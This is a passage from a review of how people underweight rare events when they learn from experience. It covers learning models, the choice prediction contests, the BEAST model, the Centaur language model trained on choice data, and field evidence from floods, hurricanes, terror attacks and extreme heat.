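Instance-based learning assumes that people remember individual outcomes. The simplest form of reinforcement learning assumes that they keep only a running average for each option, which they update by the delta rule, $V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(x_t - V_t)$. If the running average for the rare-loss gamble is +0.5 and the gamble then loses 10, a learning rate $\alpha$ of .2 lowers the average to −1.6. Spektor and Wulff fitted a model of this kind to the tax experiment.

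Whether this produces underweighting depends on the learning rate. The table gives the approximate share of rounds in which a person with full feedback and a long history would take the rare-loss gamble if they always chose the option with the higher estimate.

| Learning rate | Takes the gamble |
|---|---|
| .02 | 40% |
| .2 | 57% |
| .5 | 72% |
| 1 | 90% |

A slow learner's estimate stays near the true average of −0.1, so they refuse more often than not. Above a learning rate of around .1, people mostly gamble. By the same arithmetic, a fast learner refuses the mirror-image gamble. Reinforcement learning therefore explains recklessness about rare losses and caution about rare gains only in people who learn fast.

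In the contest, a delta rule that also took into account how much the payoffs varied scored best for paid rounds on new problems. The plain delta rule scored best on the problems used for fitting but fifth of the seven models on the new ones. Its fitted learning rate was .15, close to the point where underweighting begins.

### Separate records that can go wrong

Hotaling, Donkin and colleagues (2020) propose in *MEM-EX* that people keep a separate record, or exemplar, of every outcome. Their model does not assume that old records fade. In the model, departures from the true odds come from mistakes in storing and recalling the records, with a separate parameter for each type of mistake.

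In the small-samples model, a person making a choice recalls a few randomly picked past outcomes of each option and averages them. The fitted number was four or five. The model also allows for a default lean towards the safer or the riskier option.

People sometimes store the wrong value in memory, recording a zero as a prize or a prize as a zero. When prizes are rare, most outcomes are zeros, so most of these errors add prizes. Hotaling and colleagues estimated error rates of 6.8% for students who saw what each ball was worth as a robot arm drew it, and 11.2% for students who learned the values only when choosing. At these rates, a prize with a 10% chance would make up about 15% and 19% of the stored outcomes, respectively.

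Storage errors therefore make rare prizes seem more common, while recalling few records makes people miss them. Someone who recalls four error-free records will miss a 10% prize 66% of the time. With the two error rates, this falls to 51% and 43%. This gives a mechanism for the earlier finding that people who learn values late choose as if rare prizes were more likely. The same model can also produce either underweighting or overweighting, depending on how many errors people make and how much they recall.

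The tones and flashes that marked rare prizes in some experiments made the records of those prizes about 25% more likely to come to mind. Finally, new outcomes can overwrite older records. After each draw, every earlier record has a chance, about 10% on average, of changing to the value just seen, so the record of the first of ten draws has only a 39% chance of remaining unchanged.

Hotaling and colleagues tested overwriting with 104 students by changing the order of the draws. Students who saw all the prizes at the end of each sequence chose the riskier option 51% of the time, compared with 37% for students who saw them at the start. In another experiment with 82 students, tripling the sample size made no difference on average (41% risky choices against 42%). This result is consistent with the model but is weak evidence for it, because under the model a larger sample can shift choices in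 either direction, depending on the gamble and the order of outcomes.

Hotaling and colleagues compared the exemplar model with the delta rule by fitting both to half of each student's choices and predicting the other half. A version of the exemplar model predicted better for about 88% of the 554 students. The delta rule could match the choices better when fitted to all of them, at least in the experiment on sample size, but this advantage did not extend to predicting new choices. Hotaling and colleagues deliberately used a simple delta rule as a benchmark, and they did not test their model against instance-based learning. Every gamble paid either a prize or nothing, so their results may not apply to rare losses.

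A pilot experiment raises doubts about overwriting. Hotaling and colleagues kept every draw on the screen, so students did not have to remember them. The order of the draws still affected students who knew the values from the start, which mistaken memories could hardly explain. The effect disappeared for students who learned the values late. Perhaps the latest draws attract more attention, or people read the sequence as a trend.

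### Why these models miss the wave

The three models make different assumptions about memory but respond similarly to a rare loss. The table shows the weight each model gives to one loss among ten outcomes of the rare-loss gamble, where the true probability of a loss is .10. For the exemplar model, the weights are averages that account only for overwriting.

| When the loss occurred | Instance-based learning, decay 0.5 | Delta rule, learning rate .2 | Exemplars, overwriting rate .1 |
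|---|---|---|---|
| Last draw | .20 | .20 | .19 |
| 4 draws ago | .10 | .10 | .12 |
| 5 draws ago | .09 | .08 | .10 |
| 8 draws ago | .07 | .04 | .06 |
| 10 draws ago | .06 | .03 | .04 |

Choice rates alone can hardly distinguish models with such similar weights. In every column, the loss has the most weight right after it happens and less with each passing round. But in the data on wavy recency, compared with how they behaved after a gain, people were most willing to gamble about three rounds after a loss and most cautious 11 to 16 rounds after it. The person in the worked example does nearly the opposite, refusing for the first four rounds after a loss and gambling from the fifth.

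Adjusting the decay or the learning rate changes only how fast the weight of a past outcome falls. Inertia can delay a reaction, because someone who repeats their last choice has not yet acted on what they saw. But even at the highest fitted probability of repeating, .63, only about one person in ten would still be repeating by habit after five rounds. Inertia also cannot explain why people briefly become more willing to gamble after a loss. Noise makes choices less predictable but does not shift them in either direction at a particular time.

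An old loss has to come back to mind to produce a wave. In the similarity account, a person remembers the loss when the outcomes that preceded it occur again. Instance-based learning could also bring back an old loss, because in its original form an instance includes the situation in which the person chose, and people recall instances from similar situations. The winning entry for paid rounds in the 2010 contest kept part of this by storing the person's two previous choices with each outcome and recalling only the outcomes that followed the same two choices. The similarity account instead matches on what the options had paid.

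Lejarraga and colleagues left the situation out of their model because the two buttons always look the same, and this simpler model predicted the overall rate of risky choices better. Modellers in a contest scored on that rate have little reason to put the situation back, since a reaction that comes ten rounds late barely changes an average over 100 rounds.

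## Contests to predict choices, and models trained on choice data

A researcher who can adjust a model after seeing people's choices can usually make it match them. A model with one adjustable number per problem would match every choice rate exactly but be no help in predicting choices in a new problem. Researchers are also more likely to finish a paper when their favourite model does well, so readers mostly see the successes. For these reasons, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2010) compared models through an open contest, reported in *A Choice Prediction Competition*.

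In 2008, the organizers of a choice prediction contest tested students on one set of gambles, published the results, and invited anyone to submit a computer program that would use the payoffs and odds of a new problem to predict the share of people who would gamble. They tested other students on a second set of gambles, drawn by the same random procedure, but did not look at those results until entries had closed. Entrants had to fix every parameter in advance, so they could not tune their models to the hidden choices.

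### The tournament of 2008

Each set had 60 problems, and every problem was a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes. In about two-thirds of the gambles, one outcome had a probability below .1. The sure amount was usually close to the gamble's expected value. There was a separate contest for each of three ways of learning about the gambles. Some students read the odds and chose once, some drew outcomes freely and then chose once, and some chose 100 times for pay, seeing only the payoff from the button they pressed. Twenty students faced each problem in each condition.

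One problem offered 6.8 shekels for sure or a gamble that gained 7.3 with probability .96 and lost 8.5 otherwise. The gamble resembles the rare-loss gamble, and its expected value of 6.67 is slightly below the sure amount. Of the students who read the odds, 15% took the gamble, compared with 75% of those who drew outcomes. In the paid rounds, students took it 65% of the time.

The table shows how closely the conditions matched in the share of people who gambled on each problem. An outcome counts as rare here if its probability is below .2.

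| Problems | Reading and free draws | Reading and paid rounds | Free draws and paid rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a rare outcome, published set | −.74 | −.66 | .84 |
| With a rare outcome, hidden set | −.33 | −.60 | .76 |
| No rare outcome, published set | .30 | .51 | .84 |
| No rare outcome, hidden set | .72 | .74 | .83 |

When a problem had a rare outcome, the gambles that attracted people who read the odds tended to put off people who learned from experience. Without a rare outcome, the groups tended to like the same gambles. A random procedure chose the problems, so the gap cannot be a result of a few hand-picked examples. But the procedure also made the gap easy to see. It set the sure amount close to the gamble's expected value, so the weight people gave the rare outcome often decided their choice. Every problem also included a sure thing, and Wulff and colleagues later found the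 largest gap in problems of that kind.

### Which models won

The contest ranked entries by the mean squared difference (MSD) between predicted and observed choice rates. Erev and colleagues also converted this error into the size of an experiment. A model has a score of 15 if its predictions are about as accurate as the choice rates of 15 new participants would be:

$$ENO = \frac{S^2}{MSD - S^2/20}$$

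ENO stands for "equivalent number of observations". $S^2$ measures how much people differ from each other on the same problem. The subtraction allows for chance error in the observed rates, which came from only 20 students each. For example, the model that averages five random draws from each option had an MSD of .0251 for free draws, where $S^2$ was .2111, so its ENO is $.2111/(.0251 - .0106) \approx 14.5$.

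| Contest | Winning entry | Score | Organisers' best model | Score | Predicting 50% every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the odds | Regression on payoffs and odds | 37 | Prospect theory with random variation in choices | 81 | 1.9 |
| Free draws | Average of four rules | 26 | Average of up to nine random draws | 15 | 5.4 |
| Paid rounds | Instance-based learning | 32 | Average of up to eight remembered payoffs, including the latest | 47 | 6.8 |

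(Erev and colleagues report a score of 56 for the regression, but its published error gives 37 by their formula.)

The winning entry for free draws has four rules. Two average a small sample, one is a version of prospect theory whose fitted curve underweights rare outcomes, and one compares the options' worst outcomes, best outcomes and odds one at a time. For paid rounds, both models in the table rely on a limited set of remembered outcomes. In those rounds, a plain running average scored 4, worse than predicting 50% every time, and one that adjusted for payoff variability scored 23. Lejarraga and colleagues later beat the winning entry on the same data with a simpler version of instance-based learning.

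The contest also showed that a model's fit to known choices can overstate how well it predicts new ones. The winning entry for free draws had an error of .0099 on the published problems and .0187 on the hidden ones, while the average of five random draws had about the same error on both (.0270 and .0251). Among the models of described gambles, a nine-parameter version of prospect theory fitted the published choices better than the eventual winner but came third among the entries on the hidden ones.

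Prospect theory without random variation predicted the majority's choice in 93% of the hidden problems but scored only about 2, because it predicts that either everyone or nobody will gamble and so cannot distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one. Erev and colleagues also had 32 Harvard students play the described gambles, then paid them to predict how others had chosen. The students' median score was 1.9, the same as for predicting 50% every time.

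The model that scored 81 on described gambles scored about 2 in both experience conditions. Erev and colleagues concluded that choices from description and from experience may differ in kind, not just in a few parameter values. However, the contests required a separate model for each condition, so entrants had little reason to look for one that covered all three.

### One model for reading and experience

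The 2015 contest did ask for such a model. It extended the experiment in *From Anomalies to Forecasts* from 30 problems to 150. People in the experiment read the odds and later also saw results. *Raw data for CPC2015* (2017) contains over 330,000 of the choices they made. Erev and colleagues wanted to answer the complaint that psychologists have listed many contradictory errors but cannot predict which one will matter in a given situation, so they defined a single range of problems in which 14 known effects occur, including both the overweighting and the underweighting of rare events.

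Their own model is called BEAST, for "best estimate and sampling tools". In this model, a person values each option as

$$V = \widehat{EV} + \bar{m} + e$$

and chooses the option with the higher value. Here $\widehat{EV}$ is the person's best estimate of the option's expected value, $\bar{m}$ is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines, and $e$ is random error, which is smaller when the choice is obvious. People imagine outcomes in four different ways. The table applies each of them to the rare-loss gamble, assuming that a person imagines three outcomes in the same way, estimates the expected value correctly and makes no random error.

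| How the person imagines outcomes | Chance that the gamble looks better than 0 |
|---|---|
| In proportion to their true odds | 73% |
| As if every outcome were equally likely | 12.5% |
| By the true odds, but noting only whether each is a gain or a loss | 97% |
| By thinking of the worst outcome | 0% |

The same person can therefore seem to overweight a rare loss in one choice and underweight it in the next, even without a curve that distorts probabilities. Treating both outcomes as equally likely gives a 1-in-10 loss the weight of an even chance, while imagining a few outcomes drawn at their true odds usually leaves the loss out.

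Erev and colleagues found that feedback shifts the balance between these tendencies by making people more sensitive to the probability of regret, meaning how often the other option turns out to have paid more. The rare-loss gamble pays more than the safe option in nine rounds out of ten, so playing safe leads to regret much more often than gambling does. BEAST can therefore explain why students in the 30-problem experiment chose a gamble with a rare loss more often once they saw results, even though the odds were on the screen throughout.

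### Adding machine learning to a theory

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report a larger contest, held in 2018. Entrants were given choices from 210 problems and had to predict how choice rates would develop over the 25 rounds in 60 new problems. In total, 926 people made 694,500 choices.

Twenty entries arrived in time. The winner scored 23.7. It used a machine-learning method that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Its inputs included the payoffs and odds, measures based on psychological findings, and BEAST's prediction for the problem. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th with 15.2.

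The winning model also predicted less well when Plonsky and colleagues removed either BEAST's predictions or the separate psychological measures. Its predictions correlated at .96 with BEAST's, so the machine learning mostly made small corrections to the theory.

BEAST also did better than prospect theory on the first five rounds, when people had only the description. On new problems without feedback, BEAST scored 15.2 and prospect theory with random variation scored 7.2. Plonsky and colleagues suggest that theories that assume people understand and believe what they read may predict choices poorly even when people have only a description. The comparison somewhat favours BEAST, because its parameters came from more data and its designers helped to define the range of problems. In a comparison of 58 models on another large collection of risky choices, however, a version of prospect theory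 was the best at predicting individual people's choices.

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the published version of this work, also tested the combined model on two larger data sets. The model predicted choices more accurately than dozens of existing psychological models and than neural networks trained on a great deal of data, although large data sets had seemed to favour machine learning. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, had run what was then the largest experiment on risky choice to discover theories from the data with neural networks.

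This success supports BEAST's account of what people tend to choose more than its account of how they choose. One of the winner's inputs is the probability that one option pays more than the other minus the probability that it pays less. For the rare-loss gamble, this is $.9 - .1 = .8$ in favour of gambling. The input stands in for BEAST's sampling by the true odds, but computing it requires no sampling or memory. These contests would therefore do little to distinguish a person who imagines a few outcomes from one who prefers whatever usually pays more.

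The contest models also predict groups much better than individuals. In a separate part of the 2018 contest, entrants predicted the choices of 30 people in five problems each, given each person's choices in 25 other problems. None of the 12 entries did better than assuming that each person would choose like the average participant. At best, such models might help forecast what share of a town will buy flood insurance, but not which households will.

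### How many rules the choices need

BEAST combines several tendencies, and the winning model of 2018 had 38 inputs. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) asks whether so many mechanisms are needed to explain people's choices, and uses eight simple rules. Three of them pick the option whose worst, best or most likely outcome is better. Another three go by the most striking difference in payoffs (salience), avoid the largest possible regret, or avoid the largest possible disappointment. The last two always pick the left option or always the right one, so every choice fits at least one rule.

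Seror assigns rules to each person's choices so that they are concentrated on a few rules as much as possible, and measures this concentration with an index that would be 1 if a single rule explained every choice. In the 2018 data, the index averaged .545. The left and right rules alone guarantee about .52, so the other rules added only .028 on average. The salience rule accounts for about 40% of this excess. Adding the most-likely-outcome rule raises the share to 71%, and adding the regret rule raises it to 82%.

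The rare-loss gamble shows why people might need more than one rule. The most-likely-outcome rule recommends the gamble, which most likely gains 1. The salience rule recommends the sure 0, because the difference between losing 10 and getting 0 stands out most. The regret rule also recommends the sure 0, since gambling can leave a person 10 worse off and playing safe can leave them only 1 worse off. Regret has the opposite effect in BEAST, where its frequency matters rather than its size.

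In the 2018 data, 61.5% of people concentrated their choices on a few rules more than a fitted version of prospect theory would predict, and 52.9% did so more than BEAST would predict. BEAST therefore seems to miss some regularity in how individuals choose. But the evidence is fragile, because the 61.5% fell to 23% when Seror allowed for chance in which problems people faced, and the average excess in the 2015 data was only .006. The index also ignores the order of a person's choices, so it doesn't measure how people react to a rare loss after seeing one.

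### A language model trained on millions of choices

Researchers can also predict choices without specifying any rules. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, including gambles and repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from the written instructions and everything that has happened to that person so far in the experiment.

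Binz and colleagues held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur gave these people's actual choices a typical probability of .64, compared with .57 for specialised psychological models and .56 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well in some experiments unlike those in its training data, such as a game with three options when the closest training examples had two.

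Centaur's accuracy might come partly from habits in the sequence of choices. In the tax experiment by Yakobi and colleagues, people repeated their previous choice about 80% of the time. Consider a rule that ignores all payoffs, gives a probability of .8 to the key a person has just pressed, and splits the rest between the other two. Its typical probability for the actual choices would be

$$.8^{.8} \times .1^{.2} \approx .53$$

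compared with .41 for the random-sample model and .36 for the running average when they predicted choices at a new tax level. A model that sees past choices can therefore predict well without capturing anything about how people weigh a rare accident.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, describe earlier tests in which other researchers removed Centaur's instructions, replaced them with misleading ones, or left only the record of past choices. Centaur kept most of its accuracy, which suggested that it was exploiting such habits. Each of those studies covered only four experiments, so Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same transcripts and removed different kinds of information in about 30 experiments. When they replaced the details of the options and outcomes with generic wording but kept the past choices, the models lost 75.7% of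 what they had gained from training and did worse than chance. The models therefore use the payoffs, at least in the kinds of experiments they were trained on.

The smaller models performed much worse on 18 experiments not in the training data. Only three of the 14 predicted those choices better than the best language model without the extra training. Oh and Gobet do not regard these models as theories of the mind, because they do not explain how people make a choice. They propose using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour in a familiar kind of experiment is predictable, and so how much a psychological theory could improve. Such an estimate for small gambles would not apply to decisions about floods or pandemics.

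### Language models as participants

Horowitz and Plonsky gave these tasks to two language models, which underweighted rare events as people did but mostly followed the last payoff. After a loss of 10, the models avoided the rare-loss gamble in the next round, but the loss had almost no effect by the round after that. Unlike the people in the same experiment, the models did not show the wavy recency effect.

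Language models may also repeat what they have read about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two language models from 2024, about two imaginary currencies of equal value. When they added that people had preferred 12 units of one currency to 11 of the other, which shows only that people prefer more money, the models came to favour the first currency. The models also became more averse to losses after reading research that reported strong loss aversion, although the research described it as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test rare events. But psychologists have been publishing on the underweighting of rare events since 2003, so a language model that underweights them is not independent evidence that people do the same.

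## Field evidence on disasters

In the prediction contests, researchers set the odds of every gamble and could measure people's choices over 100 rounds. They can't set the odds of a flood, and few people live through enough floods to measure choices in the same way. Field researchers therefore compare people's behaviour before and after a disaster, or compare people who live with a danger with those who have only heard of it. If the laboratory findings carry over, people who live with a danger are likely to protect themselves too little in quiet years, and those who have only heard of it are likely to be more careful.

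### Four states of knowledge

Hertwig and Wulff group people by whether they have read about a risk, experienced it, both or neither, and use the experiments to predict what each group will do. Their main example is the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, after which 2 to 16 people in 10,000 have a seizure caused by fever.

| What the person has | Example | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | A first-time parent who looks up the side effects | Overweights the seizure and leans against the vaccine |
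| Experience only | A doctor who goes by their own patients | Underweights the seizure and leans towards the vaccine |
| Both | A doctor who has also read the statistics | Experience usually counts for more |
| Neither | Researchers in Wuhan when Covid-19 appeared | No prediction from the experiments; people use simple rules and compare the threat with known ones |

At the lower seizure rate of 2 in 10,000, a doctor would have to vaccinate 23,024 children to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one seizure. A parent's predicted decision depends on which risks the description includes. Of every 10,000 people exposed to measles, 9 to 28 die if unvaccinated and 0 to 2 if vaccinated. A parent who reads about both the seizures and the measles deaths may overweight both, and then the description no longer tilts the decision against the vaccine.

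People who have been warned about a risk and also have experience with it often find that their experience contradicts the warning. Hertwig and Wulff roughly calculated that, at the 2018 American rate of syphilis, a person would need 6,418 sexual partners for an even chance of catching it. Nearly everyone who ignores advice to use condoms therefore sees nothing go wrong.

These predictions extend results from small gambles to much larger and rarer harms, so they need checking. Homeowners near a river are a good first case, because most of them could look up their flood risk and have also lived through many years without a flood.

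### Flood insurance before and after a flood

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, by Howard Kunreuther and co-authors, describes insurance as a choice between a sure small loss and a small chance of a large one. In choices of this kind, feedback moved students towards the gamble.

American home insurance excludes flood damage, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy at federally set rates. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, counted these policies in communities across 2,704 counties from 1990 to 2007. In that time, 92% of the counties had at least one presidentially declared flood disaster. Within such a county, Gallagher treated a community as flooded if the government had paid for repairs to public property there. The timing of floods in a given place is close to random, so the change in the number of policies from the year before shows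 how the flood affected demand.

The number of flood insurance policies per person showed no trend before a flood. It rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect a difference. When a second flood hit the same community, the rise and fall repeated.

One more flood should not have taught these homeowners much, because most communities have decades of flood records and maps that show the zone of every property. To work out how much it should have taught them, Gallagher used a standard rule for learning a probability:

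$$E[p] = \frac{S + \alpha}{t + \alpha + \beta}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years on record, $S$ is the number of years with a flood, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ express what a person believed before seeing any record. If $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 9, and five of the past 50 years had a flood, the estimate is 6/60, or 10%. A flood in year 51 raises it to 7/61, or 11.5%, and after five dry years it is still 10.6%.

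Now suppose that the weight given to each year falls by 20% with every year that passes. Someone who starts from the same 10% will raise the estimate to 16% after the flood, then lower it to just under 10% after five dry years. Gallagher found that weighting all years equally generally predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline, and that the best-fitting versions of the rule discounted older floods.

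This pattern matches models in which the memory of a loss fades, such as instance-based learning or a running average. It fits poorly with models in which people recall past years at random, since they would then recall a flood from nine years ago as easily as last year's. There is also no sign of the late peak seen in laboratory choices. However, a year in the field is not equivalent to a round in an experiment, because a household may notice every heavy rain, and nobody knows which of these people count as a trial.

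Homeowners also bought more flood insurance when a flood hit another community in their television market. Their purchases rose by about a third as much as those in the flooded community. Local stations in markets with a flood ran more than three times as many stories about flooding as stations elsewhere. Viewers responded as strongly when the flooded community's flood history differed from their own as when it was similar, which suggests that the coverage reminded people of floods without teaching them much about their own risk.

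Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods with a cluster of cancer cases that came to light within three years, where people's reactions did fit the rule that weights all evidence equally. Homeowners seem to find it harder to use evidence spread over decades, even though flood maps summarise it for them.

*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance? (2014)* reports the same temporary rise in 153 Georgia counties between 1978 and 2010. Neither study shows that the usual level of insurance is too low. Most owners pay 30% to 40% more than the expected damage, so a risk-neutral owner would be right to refuse. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households (2024)* cites estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties are uninsured, but some of their owners may consider the policy a bad buy.

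### Preparing for hurricanes

Surveys can measure beliefs that insurance records don't show. As Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012, Robert Meyer, who studies decisions about risk at the Wharton School, surveyed people in New Jersey. According to Live Science's *Why People Don't Learn from Natural Disasters*, respondents greatly overestimated the chance of hurricane-force winds but did not feel worried. Of those who thought they were in a mandatory evacuation area, 16% left.

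This resembles the students who overestimated a rare loss and still took the gamble. A simpler explanation is that residents may have misunderstood the threat. Although storm surge does the most damage in a hurricane, only 38% of people living within a block of the water thought that water was the main threat, and only 54% had flood insurance. People who expected strong wind may have thought a solid house was protection enough. A flood was also no longer a rare event, because the storm was already on its way.

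*Decision science perspectives on hurricane vulnerability* draws on phone surveys from Sandy and three other storms between 2010 and 2012, and lists previous storm experience among five obstacles to preparing. Columbia University's *Why People Often Don't Properly Prepare for Hurricanes* (2018) also reports that experience can do harm, because people judge a storm's chances by how easily they recall similar ones. Someone who stayed home during a storm that turned away has, in effect, taken the rare-loss gamble once and avoided the loss.

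Meyer (2012), in *Failing to learn from experience about catastrophes*, ran two experiments in which participants invested in protection against hurricanes and had a financial incentive to learn what protection was worth. Their investments showed short-term forgetting of the kind that reinforcement learning produces. The participants themselves forgot, since no newcomers replaced those who had suffered losses.

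An article in Salon (2017) argues that people often remember the facts of a catastrophe well but their emotions fade, which makes protection hard to keep up. The article cites a rate of about one major hurricane every fifty years on the north-east coast of the United States. At that rate, 55% of people who live there for 30 years will have no such storm to remember.

### Residents and visitors during a wave of attacks

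From September 2000, attackers in Israel repeatedly struck cafés, restaurants and hotels. Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005), in *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response*, compared how foreign and Israeli guests reacted. In October 2000, foreigners spent almost 60% fewer nights in Israeli hotels and Israelis about 10% fewer. A year after the attacks began, foreigners' nights were down 80%, but Israelis' were up 20%. Coffee shops also earned more in 2002 and 2003, although the attacks had not become less frequent.

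The researchers also phoned 152 residents of Haifa. Forty per cent recalled planning to eat out less because of the attacks. Of these, 42% had changed their minds after about a month, and only one respondent in the whole sample had changed their mind in the opposite direction.

Foreign visitors had only news reports to judge the risk by, while residents repeatedly went out and came home unharmed. Their behavior differed in the direction the description-experience gap predicts, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Tourists can switch countries more easily than Israelis can replace going to cafés. Some people in Haifa ate at a bombed restaurant to support its owner. Hotel discounts may also have attracted Israelis, but their stays kept rising after the best deals, in January 2001.

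To isolate the effect of experience, Yechiam and colleagues gave 78 students a choice between two options with stated odds. The safer option lost 2 agorot a round, or 8 with probability .005. The riskier option lost 1, or 200 with probability .005. Students who chose round by round and saw the results took the riskier option in 69% of 100 rounds. Those who divided the 100 rounds between the options in advance, without seeing results, gave it 42% of the rounds. Of those who made a single choice for all 100 rounds, 40% picked it.

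A probability of 1 in 200 is closer to that of a real disaster than the probabilities in most laboratory gambles, and the experiment supports the idea that people become less cautious after uneventful rounds even when they know the odds. The evidence is not strong, because the difference between 69% and 42% is statistically significant only if one assumes its direction beforehand, and the large loss was worth about 44 US cents. The riskier option also had a very slightly lower average loss (1.995 against 2.03), so the students who came to prefer it were not making a mistake.

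Yechiam and colleagues conclude that a city recovers faster if its citizens keep going out, as New York's mayor Rudolph Giuliani urged after September 11, 2001. This is good advice only where people's fear exceeds the danger. Where the danger is large, going out without being harmed would lead people to accept a risk they ought to avoid.

### After a recent catastrophe

Americans reacted to the September 11 attacks by flying less, although most of them had flown many times without harm. According to CAUSEweb's *How people respond to terrorist attacks*, passenger miles on domestic airlines fell by 30% between August and October 2001 and had not regained their peak two years later. Some of the fall was seasonal, since August is a holiday month, and new security checks made flying slower. But many people did drive instead. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that, in the three months after the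 attacks, more Americans died on the road because they avoided flying than had died as passengers on the four hijacked planes.

Several models from the laboratory predict this reaction, though it appears to contradict the idea that experience leads to underweighting. In a running average, a crash that has just happened weighs heavily however many safe flights came before it, and its weight fades as more safe flights follow. Utility-weighted sampling also predicts a strong reaction to such an extreme event. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, concludes more generally that rare events cause too little concern on average and too much just after they occur.

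The hot stove effect can prolong the fear, because people who stop flying learn about safe flights only by hearing that other people's planes have landed. Israelis who had to keep using buses and cafés soon had new evidence about the risk, while tourists who had switched to Greece had none.

Hertwig and Wulff call the time of heightened caution a refractory period and suggest that it lasts longer after greater harm. In their examples, young drivers sped less in the two months after a severe collision. An analysis of nearly 1,300 settlements found that people moved to safer ground after major floods but were moving back towards the river by the second generation. After American floods, caution lasted up to nine years. No model derives these different durations from a common rule.

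A past scare can also prepare people for the next threat. South Koreans, who mostly ignore North Korean missile tests, responded early and vigilantly to Covid-19. Hertwig and Wulff attribute this partly to the country's 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, which had disrupted daily life.

### Why slow climate risk does not alarm

Weber argues that worry, more than calculation, moves people to protect themselves. People come to worry mainly through harm they have suffered themselves, and less through statistics. In 2006, few people in the continental United States had suffered anything they could clearly attribute to global warming. Weber thinks even farmers and fishermen might not learn enough from their own experience to become alarmed. Climate scientists, by contrast, had watched the Arctic change and were trained to trust models' output.

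This argument is hard to reconcile with Hertwig and Wulff's first state of knowledge. If reading about a rare harm led people to overweight it, published climate projections should frighten readers. Weber answers that projections describe abstract harm in the distant future, which provokes little emotion, while the sacrifices needed to prevent it are immediate and concrete. People also discount delayed benefits steeply. Someone who gave every climate risk its correct probability could therefore still refuse to make those sacrifices, so public calm about the climate is weak evidence of underweighting.

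Experience of extreme weather is now more common. Novak (2026), in *The Deadly Risks of Extreme Heat*, estimates that excess heat killed more than 25,000 people in Europe in July 2026. In the United States, *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* matches surveys with weather data from 2022. Each day that broke a local heat record made people more likely to think that excessive heat was getting worse, beyond the effect of the temperatures themselves.

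Two groups of researchers have recently compared public concern with estimated danger, county by county. Manware and colleagues (2026), in a study reported by Eos, compared deaths from extreme temperatures, wildfire smoke, floods and drought with the share of adults who expect global warming to harm them personally. They used a model to estimate that share in each county from surveys of nearly 35,000 people. It ranged from 28.5% to 60.5% and averaged 37.7%. People in the midwestern and northern states were less aware of smoke and floods than the danger warranted, and people in the west and south were less aware of drought.

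These gaps do not measure how likely people think a death is. They compare a county's death rate with its share of worried residents, which are on different scales, so they can show that concern is low relative to other places but not that it is too low. Manware and colleagues also found smaller gaps where more residents agree that global warming is happening. Those residents are almost certain to expect more harm from it, so this result is weak evidence about how information would affect concern.

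Marlon, Begotka and colleagues (2026) did the same for heat in *Experience-driven perceptions misalign with assessed heat risk in the United States*, using a federal index of heat and health. Their summary, *Most Americans underestimate how dangerous extreme heat is (2026)*, reports that most residents are at least moderately worried in only about 4% of counties. Residents of poorer and older counties tended to worry less than their risk warranted. The survey had 11,113 respondents, an average of fewer than four per county, so the local figures depend heavily on the statistical model. The measure of danger is also uncertain because, as Novak notes, American records seldom attribute a death to heat if the person had heart disease or diabetes.

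Marlon and colleagues blame people's reliance on past weather in a warming climate. This error differs from underweighting, because a person who remembers every past summer and weights each one correctly will still expect too little heat if summers become more dangerous.

### A record that understates the worst case

Even in a stable climate, past disasters can be a poor guide to future ones. Cyclone Nargis killed close to 140,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, more than twice as many as the other 675 deadly tropical cyclones of this century combined. Including Nargis more than triples the average death toll per storm, so anyone who averaged only the others would have had no warning of a disaster that large.

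Matthews and colleagues (2026) argue that deaths from extreme weather follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of a very large toll falls slowly as the toll grows. The European heatwave of 2003 killed around 70,000 people. By extending the distribution, they estimate that a heat event twice as rare would kill nearly 300,000. *The Deadliest Weather Is the Kind We Have Never Seen* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises their paper.

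A simple version of such a curve is

$$P(X > x) = C\,x^{-a}$$

where $X$ is the number of deaths, $C$ is a constant and $a$ sets how thick the tail is. Halving the probability then multiplies the toll by $2^{1/a}$. Going from 70,000 to 300,000 is a factor of about 4.3, which implies that $a$ is about 0.48. Whenever $a$ is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of the historical record never settles and jumps with each new largest event. Real tolls cannot exceed the population, but the record may still be far too short to show what an ordinary century holds.

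The estimated death toll from a heat disaster that occurs once in 500 years depends heavily on the curve used to extrapolate it. The crudest extrapolation gives tens of millions of deaths and the most cautious gives around 200,000. Matthews and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, but they do support the more modest claim that the worst event on record is a poor guide to the worst possible event.

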